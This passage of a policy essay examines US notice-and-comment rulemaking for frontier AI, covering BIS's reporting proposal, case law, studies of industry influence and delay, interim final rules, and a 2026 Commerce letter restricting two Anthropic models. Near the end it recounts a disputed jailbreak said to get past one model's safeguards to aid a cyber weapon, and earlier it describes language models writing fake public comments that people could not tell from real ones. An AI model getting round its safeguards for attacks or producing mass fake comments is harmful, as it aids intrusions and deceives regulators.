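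The comments on the BIS proposal conflicted. Chaudhry (2024) wrote *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, on the last day of the comment period. He thought the proposal was too narrow and wanted broader quarterly reports that would reflect red-team results more accurately, a confidential channel for workers at AI companies, and a registry to track large collections of chips. Critics of Biden's order argued, by contrast, that the Defense Production Act was meant for defence supplies and gave the government no power to supervise a commercial industry. BIS seems to have anticipated this objection, because much of its explanation is about military equipment and the defence industry's need for reliable models. It asked for comments on the whole proposal, especially on how often companies should report, how to store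 their sensitive answers, and where to set the thresholds.

### Conversations outside the docket

The APA doesn't stop officials from talking privately to companies while writing a rule. Officials often have to, because the companies know things that they don't. The danger is that officials will base the rule on an argument made in a private meeting, which the other side never gets to answer.

The D.C. Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981) arose from a rule on coal-fired power plants. Environmentalists complained that the coal industry had lobbied EPA intensively after the comment period ended. The court didn't prohibit late meetings, but it held that, under the Clean Air Act, EPA should put conversations of central relevance in the docket. The court also excused EPA from docketing a meeting with the President, provided the public record supported the rule.

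Many agencies have their own policies on recording contacts with outside groups, but these work only if everyone has the same information about when the agency will act. In 2007, GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that FCC staff had told some outside groups, before the public knew, which rules were coming up for a vote, so those groups knew when to make their case.

With so few developers covered, an AI regulator will probably know most of the people it regulates. A final rule may contain a change that no public comment asked for and that the agency's explanation barely mentions. Such a change is a good reason to request the meeting records under FOIA, though it doesn't prove that a company obtained it privately, since agency staff may have thought of it themselves.

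### Answering comments and changing the rule

Under *Portland Cement*, an agency has to answer a comment only if the comment shows why an alleged mistake could have affected the result. A commenter who thinks a threshold of 10²⁶ operations is too high could name a model trained with less computation that performs as well on a hacking test as models above the threshold. That would be more effective than writing that the threshold "fails to address the risks".

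In the radio case, the amateurs did roughly what the court asks for. The FCC estimated interference by assuming that signals weakened by 40 decibels for every tenfold increase in distance. The amateurs submitted three British studies suggesting that 20 decibels might be more accurate. The FCC replied that nobody had submitted information that made "a convincing argument" for a change. The court wanted the FCC to explain why the studies weren't convincing. Judge Kavanaugh dissented on this point, arguing that the evidence conflicted and that a short explanation can still be a reasoned one. He was right that an explanation can be short, but the FCC's reply gave no reason specific to these studies.

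If the comments are persuasive, the agency should change the rule, but the final rule must be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal. If the people it affects couldn't have anticipated the change, they had no real chance to comment, and the agency needs to publish a new proposal. In *BASF Wyandotte Corp. v. Costle* (OpenJurist), pesticide makers complained that EPA's final regulations differed too much from an earlier version. The court explained that judges have to be strict about notice because they defer to an agency's expertise on the assumption that comments from many sources have tested its reasoning.

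Under this doctrine, BIS could probably have adopted Chaudhry's broader quarterly reports, since it had asked about reporting. His chip registry could have imposed duties on people who had no reason to read the proposal, so BIS would probably have needed a second round of comments before adopting it. It is less clear whether BIS could have lowered the threshold to 10²⁵ without one. BIS had invited comments on thresholds, but a developer well below 10²⁶ might reasonably have thought it could ignore the proposal.

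An awkward side effect of the doctrine is that an agency may have to start again if it learns a lot from comments, even though it could have carried on by ignoring them. The easiest way to find unexpected changes is to compare the regulatory text in the two notices line by line, because an agency may play down important changes in its own summary.

### The wait, and the courts

The agency must normally publish the final rule at least 30 days before the rule takes effect, so that people can prepare. It can skip the wait for good cause, which it must explain, or if the rule relieves a restriction. The publication and effective dates both appear in the Federal Register, so readers can easily check whether the agency waited.

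People with standing can then sue. A court can review whether the agency followed the required steps, considered the evidence and explained its choice. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. NRDC* (1978) that courts usually can't demand extra steps.

That case began in 1972, when the Atomic Energy Commission proposed a rule on how reactor licensing should count the environmental effects of reprocessing nuclear fuel and disposing of the waste. The Commission held a hearing, but the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had no chance to cross-examine witnesses or demand documents. The D.C. Circuit overturned the rule. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent and told the lower court to review the rule on its merits. It held that courts generally can't require more procedure than the APA does, although an agency may offer more.

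The Court reasoned that if judges chose the best procedure for each rule afterwards, agencies couldn't predict what would satisfy a court and would protect themselves by holding something like a trial every time. Judges would also be deciding in hindsight, already knowing what record the hearing had produced. And the Court didn't accept that more procedure automatically makes a better record.

NRDC argued that issues of great public importance deserve more than the minimum procedure. The Court left that judgment to agencies, even though the case concerned waste that might need to be isolated for hundreds of thousands of years. A court seems unlikely to treat an AI threshold as more deserving. People who want to cross-examine a developer's engineers in public will have to persuade the regulator or Congress to allow it.

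*Vermont Yankee* also casts doubt on the duty to disclose technical data. In the radio case, Kavanaugh wrote that *Portland Cement* rested on "a shaky legal foundation" because the APA's text says nothing about publishing studies. He followed it only because it bound him. The majority replied that it was adding no procedure, only enforcing the right to comment, which means little if the agency hides its evidence. Judge David Tatel gave a separate reason for disclosure, which was that courts must review "the whole record" and an agency can't remove the inconvenient parts of a study it relied on. Tatel's argument seems more likely to survive if the Supreme Court ever overturns *Portland Cement*. But it would guarantee disclosure only after someone sued, when the rule might already be in force.

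Kavanaugh's larger complaint was that courts had turned a simple, quick procedure into a laborious one. The nuclear case gives him some support. InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, records that the dispute over the fuel-cycle rule returned to the Supreme Court, which upheld the Commission's approach in 1983, eleven years after the first proposal.

### What became of the reporting proposal

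The BIS proposal never reached a court. The policy database AGORA listed it as not yet final in a summary based on a copy from November 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a commentary by the law firm Jenner & Block, calls the order "now-repealed". BIS never issued a final rule, so it never had to answer Chaudhry, defend its use of the Defense Production Act, or explain the 300-gigabit figure.

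Drafting, internal review and an election did much more to stop the rule than the comment period did. BIS took 317 days from Biden's order to publish the proposal, allowed 30 days for comments, and then had 101 days before Trump's inauguration. A 60-day comment period would still have left more than two months to finish the rule.

### Rulemaking time and model releases

Even a faster agency might struggle to keep up with AI. Epoch AI ranks models on an index that combines many tests of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

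The table compares that median with four timetables. The times for answering comments are assumptions, and the last row adds two White House reviews of 90 days each.

| Timetable | Comments | Answering | Wait | Total | Median leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rushed | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 90 days | 1.8 |
| Brisk | 60 days | 60 days | 30 days | 150 days | 3.1 |
| Thorough | 60 days | 180 days | 30 days | 270 days | 5.5 |
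| Thorough, with both reviews | 60 days | 180 days | 30 days | 450 days | 9.2 |

A 60-day comment period and the 30-day wait together take nearly twice the median time a model holds the lead, not counting the time needed to read the comments. The thorough timetable would have fitted within the year that GPT-4 led, but today five models would lose the lead before it ended. None of these totals includes time for drafting.

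This is a serious problem for a rule about a particular model, but less serious for a rule about a class of models. A duty to report every training run above 10²⁶ operations applies to each new leader without amendment. The lead can also pass between two closely matched companies without either model being much more dangerous than the last. A general rule goes out of date when a model has a capability that the required tests don't cover, or becomes dangerous while staying under the threshold. That probably happens less often than every seven weeks, although Epoch's index doesn't measure it. If a danger can't wait even 90 days, agencies usually issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it.

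### Putting thresholds in an annex

An agency can also save time by keeping the duties in the main rule and putting the numbers in an annex that it can update quickly. BIS expected to update its technical conditions as AI advanced, but it wrote them into the regulation itself, so it would have had to amend the regulation each time.

Moving the numbers to an annex wouldn't have changed much, because an annex to a legislative rule is part of the rule, and amending it normally requires notice and comment. If the agency puts the number in guidance instead, a court may treat it like the eight-foot fence requirement in *Hoctor* and require comment anyway. A separate annex does save drafting time and limit the argument to a few figures, but the agency must still hold a comment period and normally wait 30 days before the change takes effect. Raising a reporting threshold relieves a restriction, so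 the agency can skip the 30-day wait, but it can't use that exception when it lowers a threshold to catch a new danger.

Congress could go further and let an agency change the annex without taking comments. That would be fast, but it would remove public scrutiny from the part of the rule where comments are most useful.

It is also unclear whether agencies would use the power. The FCC adopted its 40-decibel assumption in 1989 as a stopgap until someone developed a better way to measure, and was still defending it in court nearly two decades later. In 2021, the D.C. Circuit reviewed the FCC's 1996 limits on human exposure to radio waves and ordered the agency to explain why it had kept them. Even the slowest timetable in the table takes only about 15 months, so the procedure can't account for delays of 19 and 25 years. Requiring agencies to review each number by a deadline, and to publish their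 reasons for keeping or changing it, would do more to prevent this kind of neglect than a faster procedure.

A formula might work better than an annex. The rule could cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the computation used in the largest run so far, and the agency could publish the updated threshold every quarter. People would comment once, on the formula, and later updates would only require recalculating the threshold. One weakness is that the amount of computation can be a poor guide to what a model can do. Outsiders would also need to know the size of the largest run to check the threshold, and the BIS proposal would have kept that information confidential.

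## What comments change and whether openness earns acceptance

BIS never finished its reporting rule, so nobody can say whether the comments would have changed it. For rules that agencies did finish, researchers have usually compared the proposal with the final text and checked whether the changes match what commenters wanted. This method shows whose requests agencies tend to grant, but it can't prove that a comment caused a change. Agency staff may already have had doubts about a requirement, or a company may have made the same point by phone.

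### Whose comments change rules

In the best-known study, *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters had an important influence on the final rules and that other commenters did not. The influence of business grew as its share of the comments rose.

*The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States*, a research review by Yackee (2019), describes her study of 36 Transportation Department rules. Businesses commented heavily and seemed to sway some of the rules, but they did not dominate. Yackee thinks state and local governments may have helped prevent that by giving officials a second source of information.

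Agencies also seem more willing to change a rule's wording than its substance. *When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center paper on rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify the language succeeded more than half the time, significantly more often than requests to change the substance.

One innocent explanation for the business advantage is that companies know more. Research that Yackee reviews suggests officials pay more attention to technical arguments than to moral or personal ones, and companies can afford to produce technical arguments. Kenny, Libgober and colleagues (2024) examined more than 260,000 comments on financial rules that followed the 2008 crisis, and found that wealthier organisations were more likely to take part and to get what they asked for. If these organisations' comments corrected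 real mistakes, the public gained too.

*Comments that Count* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that this explanation is complete. It covers corporate-governance rules at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets. Public companies mostly wrote in favour of management, and those that did tended to be less well governed. The Commission was more likely to cite public companies' letters in its final rules and to make material changes towards their positions, particularly when they argued for management. Expertise may explain part of this influence, but the companies with the most expertise in avoiding shareholders' scrutiny also had a reason to weaken the rules.

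### Contacts before the proposal

Most of these studies start with the published proposal, by which time an agency has made many of its choices. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, also studied the period before the proposal for 90 EPA rules, nearly all of the agency's limits on toxic air pollution from large industrial sites such as coke ovens and boat factories. Law students used EPA's docket indexes, which listed letters, calls and meetings from before each proposal as well as the formal comments, to record who had contacted the agency and when. The students also read EPA's explanation of each final rule and classified the significant changes by whether they weakened or strengthened the rule.

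Industry sent 81 percent of the formal comments, while public interest groups sent 4 percent and commented on fewer than half of the rules. On average, commenters raised 22 significant issues per rule, and EPA made changes on 13 of them. Of the significant changes, 83 percent weakened the rule. EPA rejected about a third of the comments that sought a weaker rule and more than half of those that sought a stronger one.

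The imbalance was far worse before EPA proposed a rule. The agency logged an average of 84 informal contacts with industry per rule, plus 86 written exchanges from its formal requests for information. State regulators averaged nine contacts. Public interest groups averaged 0.7, which means they had no recorded contact on at least a quarter of the rules.

One EPA official said that without industry's help the agency would end up writing ridiculous rules out of textbooks. But companies could do much more than answer questions. Wagner and colleagues quote a corporate official whose team spent nine months drafting a regulation, complete with a preamble and technical data. The team gave EPA the 300-page document before the agency had really begun work on the rule, and the official said it had "a tremendous impact".

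The study's evidence on how rules changed is weaker than its contact counts. The students generally couldn't tell who had asked for a change, so the researchers assumed that industry was behind the weakening ones. They also couldn't reliably separate large changes from small ones, and the students often disagreed about which changes favoured public interest groups. EPA may also have made some proposals too strict on purpose, expecting to retreat. EPA had no duty to log early contacts and certainly missed some, but omissions could explain the gap of 84 to 0.7 only if it had missed a huge number of contacts with public interest groups.

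The study could not measure how much the early contacts mattered, because no public text shows what EPA would have proposed without them. This is the best argument for disclosing contacts that take place before a proposal, as well as publishing the proposal itself. If a developer persuades a regulator to drop independent testing from an AI rule before the draft is published, few commenters will know that testing was ever an option. Anyone who later compares the proposal with the final rule will find no change on testing and may conclude that industry had no influence.

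A useful log would give the date, participants and subject of each contact, and attach any regulatory text that an outsider supplied. It could leave out trade secrets. Keeping such a log would take an AI regulator little work because there are so few frontier developers. Disclosure might make some companies less frank, though a company that wants a workable rule still has a strong reason to explain its technology. A log also wouldn't get absent groups to take part. The agency would have to invite them, and they would need people who could follow the discussion.

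Similar imbalances appear later, during White House review, when OIRA meets with outside groups. The Center for Progressive Reform, which campaigns for stronger regulation, found that industry supplied 65 percent of the participants in these meetings and public interest groups 12 percent. Rules discussed at the meetings were 29 percent more likely to change, although lobbyists may ask for meetings about rules that were already likely to change.

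Bargaining continues after an agency publishes a final rule. EPA revised about 70 percent of 90 air-toxics rules at least once, and those rules averaged five revisions each, most of them without notice and comment. Wagner found in *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* that appeals courts reviewed only 8 percent of the 90 rules.

### Whether procedure causes delay

Many American lawyers think that rulemaking already has too much procedure, and that adding more would worsen a problem they call ossification. On this view, courts, presidents and Congress have added so many requirements to notice and comment since the mid-1970s that agencies finish some rules too slowly, abandon others, and turn to guidance to avoid the process.

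Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked this against the record of the Interior Department, which manages federal land and wildlife. They matched proposals to final rules, finding 2,792 proposals and 2,718 final rules between 1950 and 1990, and compared the years before 1976 with the years after. If the thesis was right, the department should have issued fewer rules in the second period, abandoned more proposals and taken longer to finish the rest.

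The Interior Department's output of both proposed and final rules rose by more than half. This comparison excludes the years before 1955, when the department largely ignored notice and comment because it considered its work exempt. Within the department, the Fish and Wildlife Service increased its rulemaking by more than 170 percent, while proposals from the Bureau of Indian Affairs fell by 28 percent. The Yackees concluded that the evidence for ossification was mixed and fairly weak, and that the department could still issue many rules relatively quickly.

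Yackee and Yackee's *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, which covers all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006, largely disconfirmed the thesis that procedural constraints ossify rulemaking, making it slower and less frequent. It found that these constraints may speed rules up at first, though the effect may fade or reverse as a proposal gets older. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes an earlier study of 150 EPA rules by Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong, who found barely any meaningful link between White House review and how long a rule took. For *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, Yackee and Yackee (2025) surveyed 1,460 leaders of state agencies and again found agencies issuing numerous rules.

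The law professor Richard Pierce was not persuaded by the Yackees. In *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, he argues that the length of a rulemaking means little until somebody decides how long is too long. He would ask people with expertise in each agency's work to decide, and a great many of them say that ossification causes serious problems. This is a slightly odd reply, since the Yackees had set out to test whether that belief was true. But he has a point about needing a standard, because an agency can be as quick as it was in 1960 and still be too slow for the problem it faces.

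These results are also hard to apply to AI. A count of rules gives a minor change to a hunting regulation the same weight as a bitterly contested rule, and it leaves out rules that agencies never dared to propose. The Yackees also measure delay only from the date of the proposal. BIS took most of a year to propose its AI reporting rule, and none of that time would have counted. The studies make it hard to believe that a comment period by itself severely hampers an agency. They are much less informative about an agency's first rule on an unfamiliar technology when the White House is watching and rich companies are opposed.

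Tight deadlines may also increase industry's influence over rules. Courts had set deadlines for 73 percent of the air-toxics rules, probably because environmental groups sued to get the rules out on time. Wagner and colleagues suspect that the deadlines made EPA more dependent on industry, which could supply the necessary information fastest. Similarly, if a legislature gives an AI regulator 60 days to write a threshold, the regulator may adopt one that developers drafted.

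### Mass comments and fake ones

In 2017, the FCC received more than 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal net-neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. New York Attorney General Letitia James found that 18 million of the comments were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021).

Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million to generate more than 8.5 million fake comments in favour of repealing net neutrality rules, as The Republic's *NY AG* reports. The group hired marketing companies to recruit real supporters, but millions of comments were submitted under the names of real people who hadn't agreed to them. Investigators found that the campaign was meant to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal, according to Fierce Network. Some fake comments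 also opposed repeal. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* says that a single college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million of these.

Investigators could catch these campaigns partly because the comments repeated the same wording. Language models remove that clue by wording each comment differently. In 2019, Max Weiss, a Harvard student, tested this on a federal website taking comments on Idaho's plans for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. He used GPT-2, an early language model far weaker than current ones, to write 1,001 comments and submitted them automatically. They made up more than half of the 1,810 comments the site received. Weiss then told the agency and withdrew them. He reports in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* (2019) that people who tried to tell the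 machine's comments from human ones did no better than guessing.

In June 2025, the board of the South Coast air-quality district, which covers much of the Los Angeles area, voted 7 to 5 against rules meant to move buyers away from gas furnaces and water heaters. The *Los Angeles Times* later reported that opponents had generated more than 20,000 comments through CiviClick, an advocacy platform that uses AI. When the district's staff contacted a few of the supposed authors, some said they had not written the comments. That sample is too small to estimate how many comments were false, and the board may have rejected the rules for other reasons.

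Fake comments do the most damage when officials treat comments as votes. Agencies are legally required to answer significant arguments, but they need to answer each argument only once, however many people submit it. Even honest mass campaigns are a poor guide to public opinion. *Public Pressure*, a study of why agencies sometimes get so many comments, found that most commenters supported draft policies under President Obama and opposed them under President Trump, which reflected the politics of the groups that organised the campaigns. It also found that the campaigns concentrate on a small share of policies. A technical rule on model testing might attract no campaign, or a great many comments if a well-known group took it up.

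In 2021, the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, recommended that agencies use software to group identical comments and let people request the removal of comments that someone else filed in their names. Neither measure does much about thousands of differently worded comments from invented people. Software could group those by argument, which would help staff find comments that contain new evidence.

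One fabricated test result could do more harm to a frontier AI rule than a million fabricated opinions. If a commenter reports a test in which a model below the computing threshold broke into networks, the agency should try to repeat the test before moving the threshold. Requiring all commenters to prove their identity would be worse, because employees who fear retaliation might stop commenting.

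### Whether people accept a rule more readily

A comment period might also make people more willing to accept a rule, even if the text doesn't change. Psychologists have studied how fair procedures affect perceived legitimacy under the name of procedural justice. Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) draws on interviews with 1,575 Chicago residents about the police and courts, 804 of whom were interviewed again a year later. Their view of the authorities' legitimacy depended more on whether they felt officials had treated them fairly than on whether the result had gone their way. But it's hard to separate cause from effect in a survey, since people who already trust the police may be quicker to call their treatment fair.

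In an experiment reported in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave 179 students a task and set them a work goal. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter fixed the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest. Those who spoke too late to change anything still thought it fairer than those who had no say.

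This result is a reason not to treat public acceptance as proof of a good procedure. An agency might win some goodwill by holding a comment period even if it had already decided to ignore the comments, at least until commenters noticed.

The evidence that letting people watch a decision increases acceptance is weaker than the evidence for giving them a say in it. *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?*, by Jenny de Fine Licht, Daniel Naurin, Peter Esaiasson and colleagues (2014), tested the effect of transparency by having participants read invented accounts of representatives making a decision in a school. The accounts differed in how open the process was, how the representatives behaved, and whether they explained their decision. Transparency raised acceptance of the procedure, but full openness was usually unnecessary. Representatives who met behind closed doors and then carefully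 justified their decision gained about as much acceptance as those who met in the open. Open meetings did better only when the representatives came close to an ideal of reasoned deliberation, and bargaining in public brought no additional acceptance.

Openness can also lower acceptance. In *Do We Really Want to Know?* (2011), de Fine Licht found that showing people how officials set priorities in public health care could make their decisions seem less legitimate. Her follow-up study of 1,032 participants, *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (2014), found that transparency helped less when a decision involved trade-offs that people find morally troubling. *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government* (2013), by Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues, compared the Netherlands with South Korea and found that transparency had weak and sometimes negative effects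 on trust in both countries.

None of these experiments concerned an AI safety rule, but the health-care results may be the nearest guide. A rule that lets companies release models with some small chance of helping a terrorist is also a decision about how much danger to accept and for what benefit. Publishing that reasoning could easily make the rule less popular. This would be a bad argument against disclosure, because people may be objecting to a trade-off that officials had previously hidden, and in that case their lower opinion of the rule would be better informed than their earlier trust.

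How much an open process matters depends on what people stand to lose. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), Esaiasson, Mikael Persson and colleagues found in a series of experiments that people's acceptance depended much more on getting the outcome they wanted than on the procedure. An open meeting or a well-written explanation probably won't win over a developer that has to hold back a profitable model, though the explanation would still give it something specific to challenge.

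## Acting first and taking comments afterwards

A regulator that learns of a dangerous flaw in a widely used AI model can't sensibly spend 60 days collecting comments before acting. American law lets agencies put some rules into force first and ask for comments later. Agencies may also like this order for worse reasons, because it is faster and keeping a rule is easier than getting one adopted, so the law expects them to justify skipping the comment period.

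### The good-cause test

The APA allows an agency to skip notice and comment if it has "good cause" to find the procedure "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The agency must publish this finding with the rule and briefly explain it. According to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012), agencies may call comment impracticable when they have to meet a statutory deadline, unnecessary when they are making technical corrections, and contrary to the public interest in an emergency.

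The agency can then issue an interim final rule and invite comments on it. Despite the word "interim," the rule binds people as fully as any other, and the APA doesn't make it expire.

Courts read the good-cause exception narrowly. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), the D.C. Circuit considered an interim rule that let makers of heavy diesel engines pay a penalty and keep selling engines that exceeded a pollution limit. EPA had issued the rule mainly to help one manufacturer, Navistar, whose chosen technology didn't meet the limit. Competitors that had paid to comply sued and won. The court held that one company's predicament was not an emergency and that EPA was not excused from taking comments first just because the rule was temporary.

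The same court accepted good cause in *Jifry v. FAA* (2004). Aviation officials had made rules, without prior comment, for revoking the certificates of pilots they considered security threats. The rules came sixteen months after the September 11 attacks, so courts apparently don't require the danger to be days away when the possible harm is that serious. But an agency usually can't rely on an emergency caused by its own delay. In 2018, a federal appeals court in New York ruled that a highway-safety agency lacked good cause to postpone higher fines on carmakers without taking comments, because the agency had caused the time pressure itself.

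A court would probably want evidence of a particular danger before it let an agency issue an AI rule without taking comments first. The rapid improvement of models is a weak reason because an agency could use it to skip comments on any AI rule for as long as progress continued. An agency would have a much better case if its own tests showed that a model about to go on sale could break into hospital networks.

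A rule can also survive a doubtful claim of good cause if the agency takes comments afterwards. In *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), the Supreme Court considered exemptions that let more employers leave contraception out of their health plans. Federal departments had issued the exemptions as interim final rules, taken comments, and then adopted nearly identical final rules. The Court upheld the procedure because the interim rules had given the public the notice that the APA requires. It declined to consider whether the departments had kept an open mind, and it did not decide whether they had good cause for acting first. Opponents of an interim rule therefore have a strong reason to sue before the agency finalises it.

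### How often agencies skip the proposal

GAO studied a random sample of 1,338 final rules from 2003 to 2010. It estimated that agencies issued about 35 percent of major rules and about 44 percent of other rules without first publishing a proposal. Major rules are those with large economic effects, such as $100 million or more a year. Agencies cited good cause for 77 percent of the major rules they issued without a proposal.

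Congress was responsible for much of the haste, so these figures don't show that agencies abused the exception. GAO looked more closely at 123 major rules issued without a proposal. In 84 of them, the agency cited a statute that allowed or required it to skip the proposal, specified what the rule had to contain, or set a deadline that left too little time for a proposal.

The record on later comments is worse. Agencies asked for comments on 77 of the 123 rules, but for 26 of those they neither answered the comments nor issued a follow-up rule. One of the 26, which defined "pre-existing condition" under the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, drew 4,627 comments. Agencies never asked for comments on the other 46 rules, so only 51 of the 123, or 41 percent, led to an answer or a follow-up rule.

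GAO also found that agencies often improved their rules when they did respond. The agencies that chose to respond may have been the ones already willing to make changes, so the others might have improved their rules less by responding. GAO recommended that the White House Office of Management and Budget issue guidance encouraging agencies to respond to these comments. The office agreed that agencies should respond but doubted that guidance would help much, and GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

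### Repealing rules without comment

Agencies can use the good-cause exception to remove protections as well as add them. In a memorandum of 9 April 2025, President Trump told agencies to repeal regulations that were unlawful under ten listed Supreme Court decisions, and to skip notice and comment where the exception allowed. He reasoned that keeping an unlawful regulation is contrary to the public interest, and that comments are unnecessary when a Supreme Court ruling requires the repeal.

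The second argument works if the regulation is plainly unlawful under the ruling, because no comment could change the result. But people often disagree about whether a ruling applies to a particular regulation, and comments could help an agency get that right. The D.C. Circuit has also confined "unnecessary" to routine changes that matter little to industry or the public. If Congress gives an agency power to regulate frontier AI, a later administration could use the memorandum's reasoning to declare a testing requirement unlawful and delete it without taking comments. Someone with standing would then have to sue to restore the comment period.

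### The AI diffusion rule

In January 2025, the Biden administration's last month, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* as an interim final rule. The rule limited exports of advanced chips to most of the world and added a control on exports of the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. BIS didn't need good cause to skip prior comment, because the export-control statute excludes such rules from the APA's comment requirement.

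The rule took effect on 13 January, but BIS gave exporters until 15 May to comply with most of it and until January 2026 to meet some of the security conditions for data centres. BIS explained that people needed time to understand the rule and comment on it before they had to follow it. Companies could use some new permissions immediately, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

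However, BIS also set 15 May as the deadline for comments. Four months was generous compared with the 30 days it had allowed for comments on its AI reporting proposal. But a comment that arrived on the last day couldn't have changed what exporters had to do that day, and BIS would have had little time to act even on comments that arrived in April. If BIS had closed comments in mid-March, people would still have had two months to write them, and BIS would have had two months to read them and correct mistakes before most of the duties applied.

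On 13 May, two days before both deadlines, BIS announced in a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), that it was rescinding the rule and had told its officials not to enforce it. It said it would publish a regulation to formalise the rescission and issue a replacement later. The Federal Register's record of the rule showed 67 comments that month.

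The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, which left exporters unsure what to do. Felice Laird, a trade consultant and former Commerce official, told a government advisory committee that June, "Either fix it or don't." Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025) reports that she would have advised a client to follow the rules as published. The draft that BIS withdrew from White House review in March 2026 would have replaced the diffusion rule.

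In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the press release was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. The law firm Pillsbury reports that GAO decided in May 2026 that the instruction not to enforce the existing rule did count as a rule, and that BIS had never sent it to Congress. GAO also found that the planned rescission wasn't ready for review, because BIS hadn't taken the steps needed to repeal anything.

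BIS formally rescinded the diffusion rule in November 2026, eighteen months after the press release, through another interim final rule. The new rule also added controls on chips in data centres that sell remote computing to Chinese companies, and required licences for advanced chips going to five more countries, including Singapore and Brazil. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS released the text on 16 November and put it into force three days later. The law firm says some of the changes were unexpected and will greatly affect many industries.

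The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that BIS is taking comments for 60 days after the new rule took effect, and that data centres already serving the affected companies have 90 days to get a licence. BIS therefore has about a month between the end of the comment period and the licence deadline to fix any problems for those data centres. This is a slight improvement on the diffusion rule, but it doesn't help exporters who needed a licence from the first day.

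### The letter of 12 June 2026

The diffusion rule at least had a public text and a comment docket. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic AI models by private letter, and the restriction took effect within hours.

The models were Claude Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and Claude Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards that Anthropic had released to the public. Three days after their launch, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He said the company now needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, in the United States or abroad. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the letter warned of civil and criminal penalties, and the restriction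 would last until BIS sent another letter.

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reports that the company may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

The government didn't publish the letter. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The public had to rely on Anthropic's description until reporters obtained the text, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, four days after the shutdown.

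In the letter, Lutnick formally cited the danger of military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia exploiting the models, according to a Reuters report relayed in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). Officials and their allies gave the press a more specific reason. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak (a way around Fable's safeguards). He said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior White House official told Politico that the export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

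Anthropic disputed almost all of this in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find too. Anthropic said it had tested Fable's safeguards with the US government and others for thousands of hours before launch. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

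Anthropic had some informal warning if the officials' account is right, and the letter followed a failed attempt to persuade it, but if Anthropic is right, Commerce shut down a widely used product over a weakness that its competitors shared. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists objected to the ban, but no one could check the two accounts against an official description of the evidence. Even the published letter wouldn't have resolved the disagreement, because its formal reason concerned foreign spies and the argument was about a jailbreak. A developer reading the letter couldn't have worked out how good its own safeguards needed to be.

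### Whether Commerce had the power

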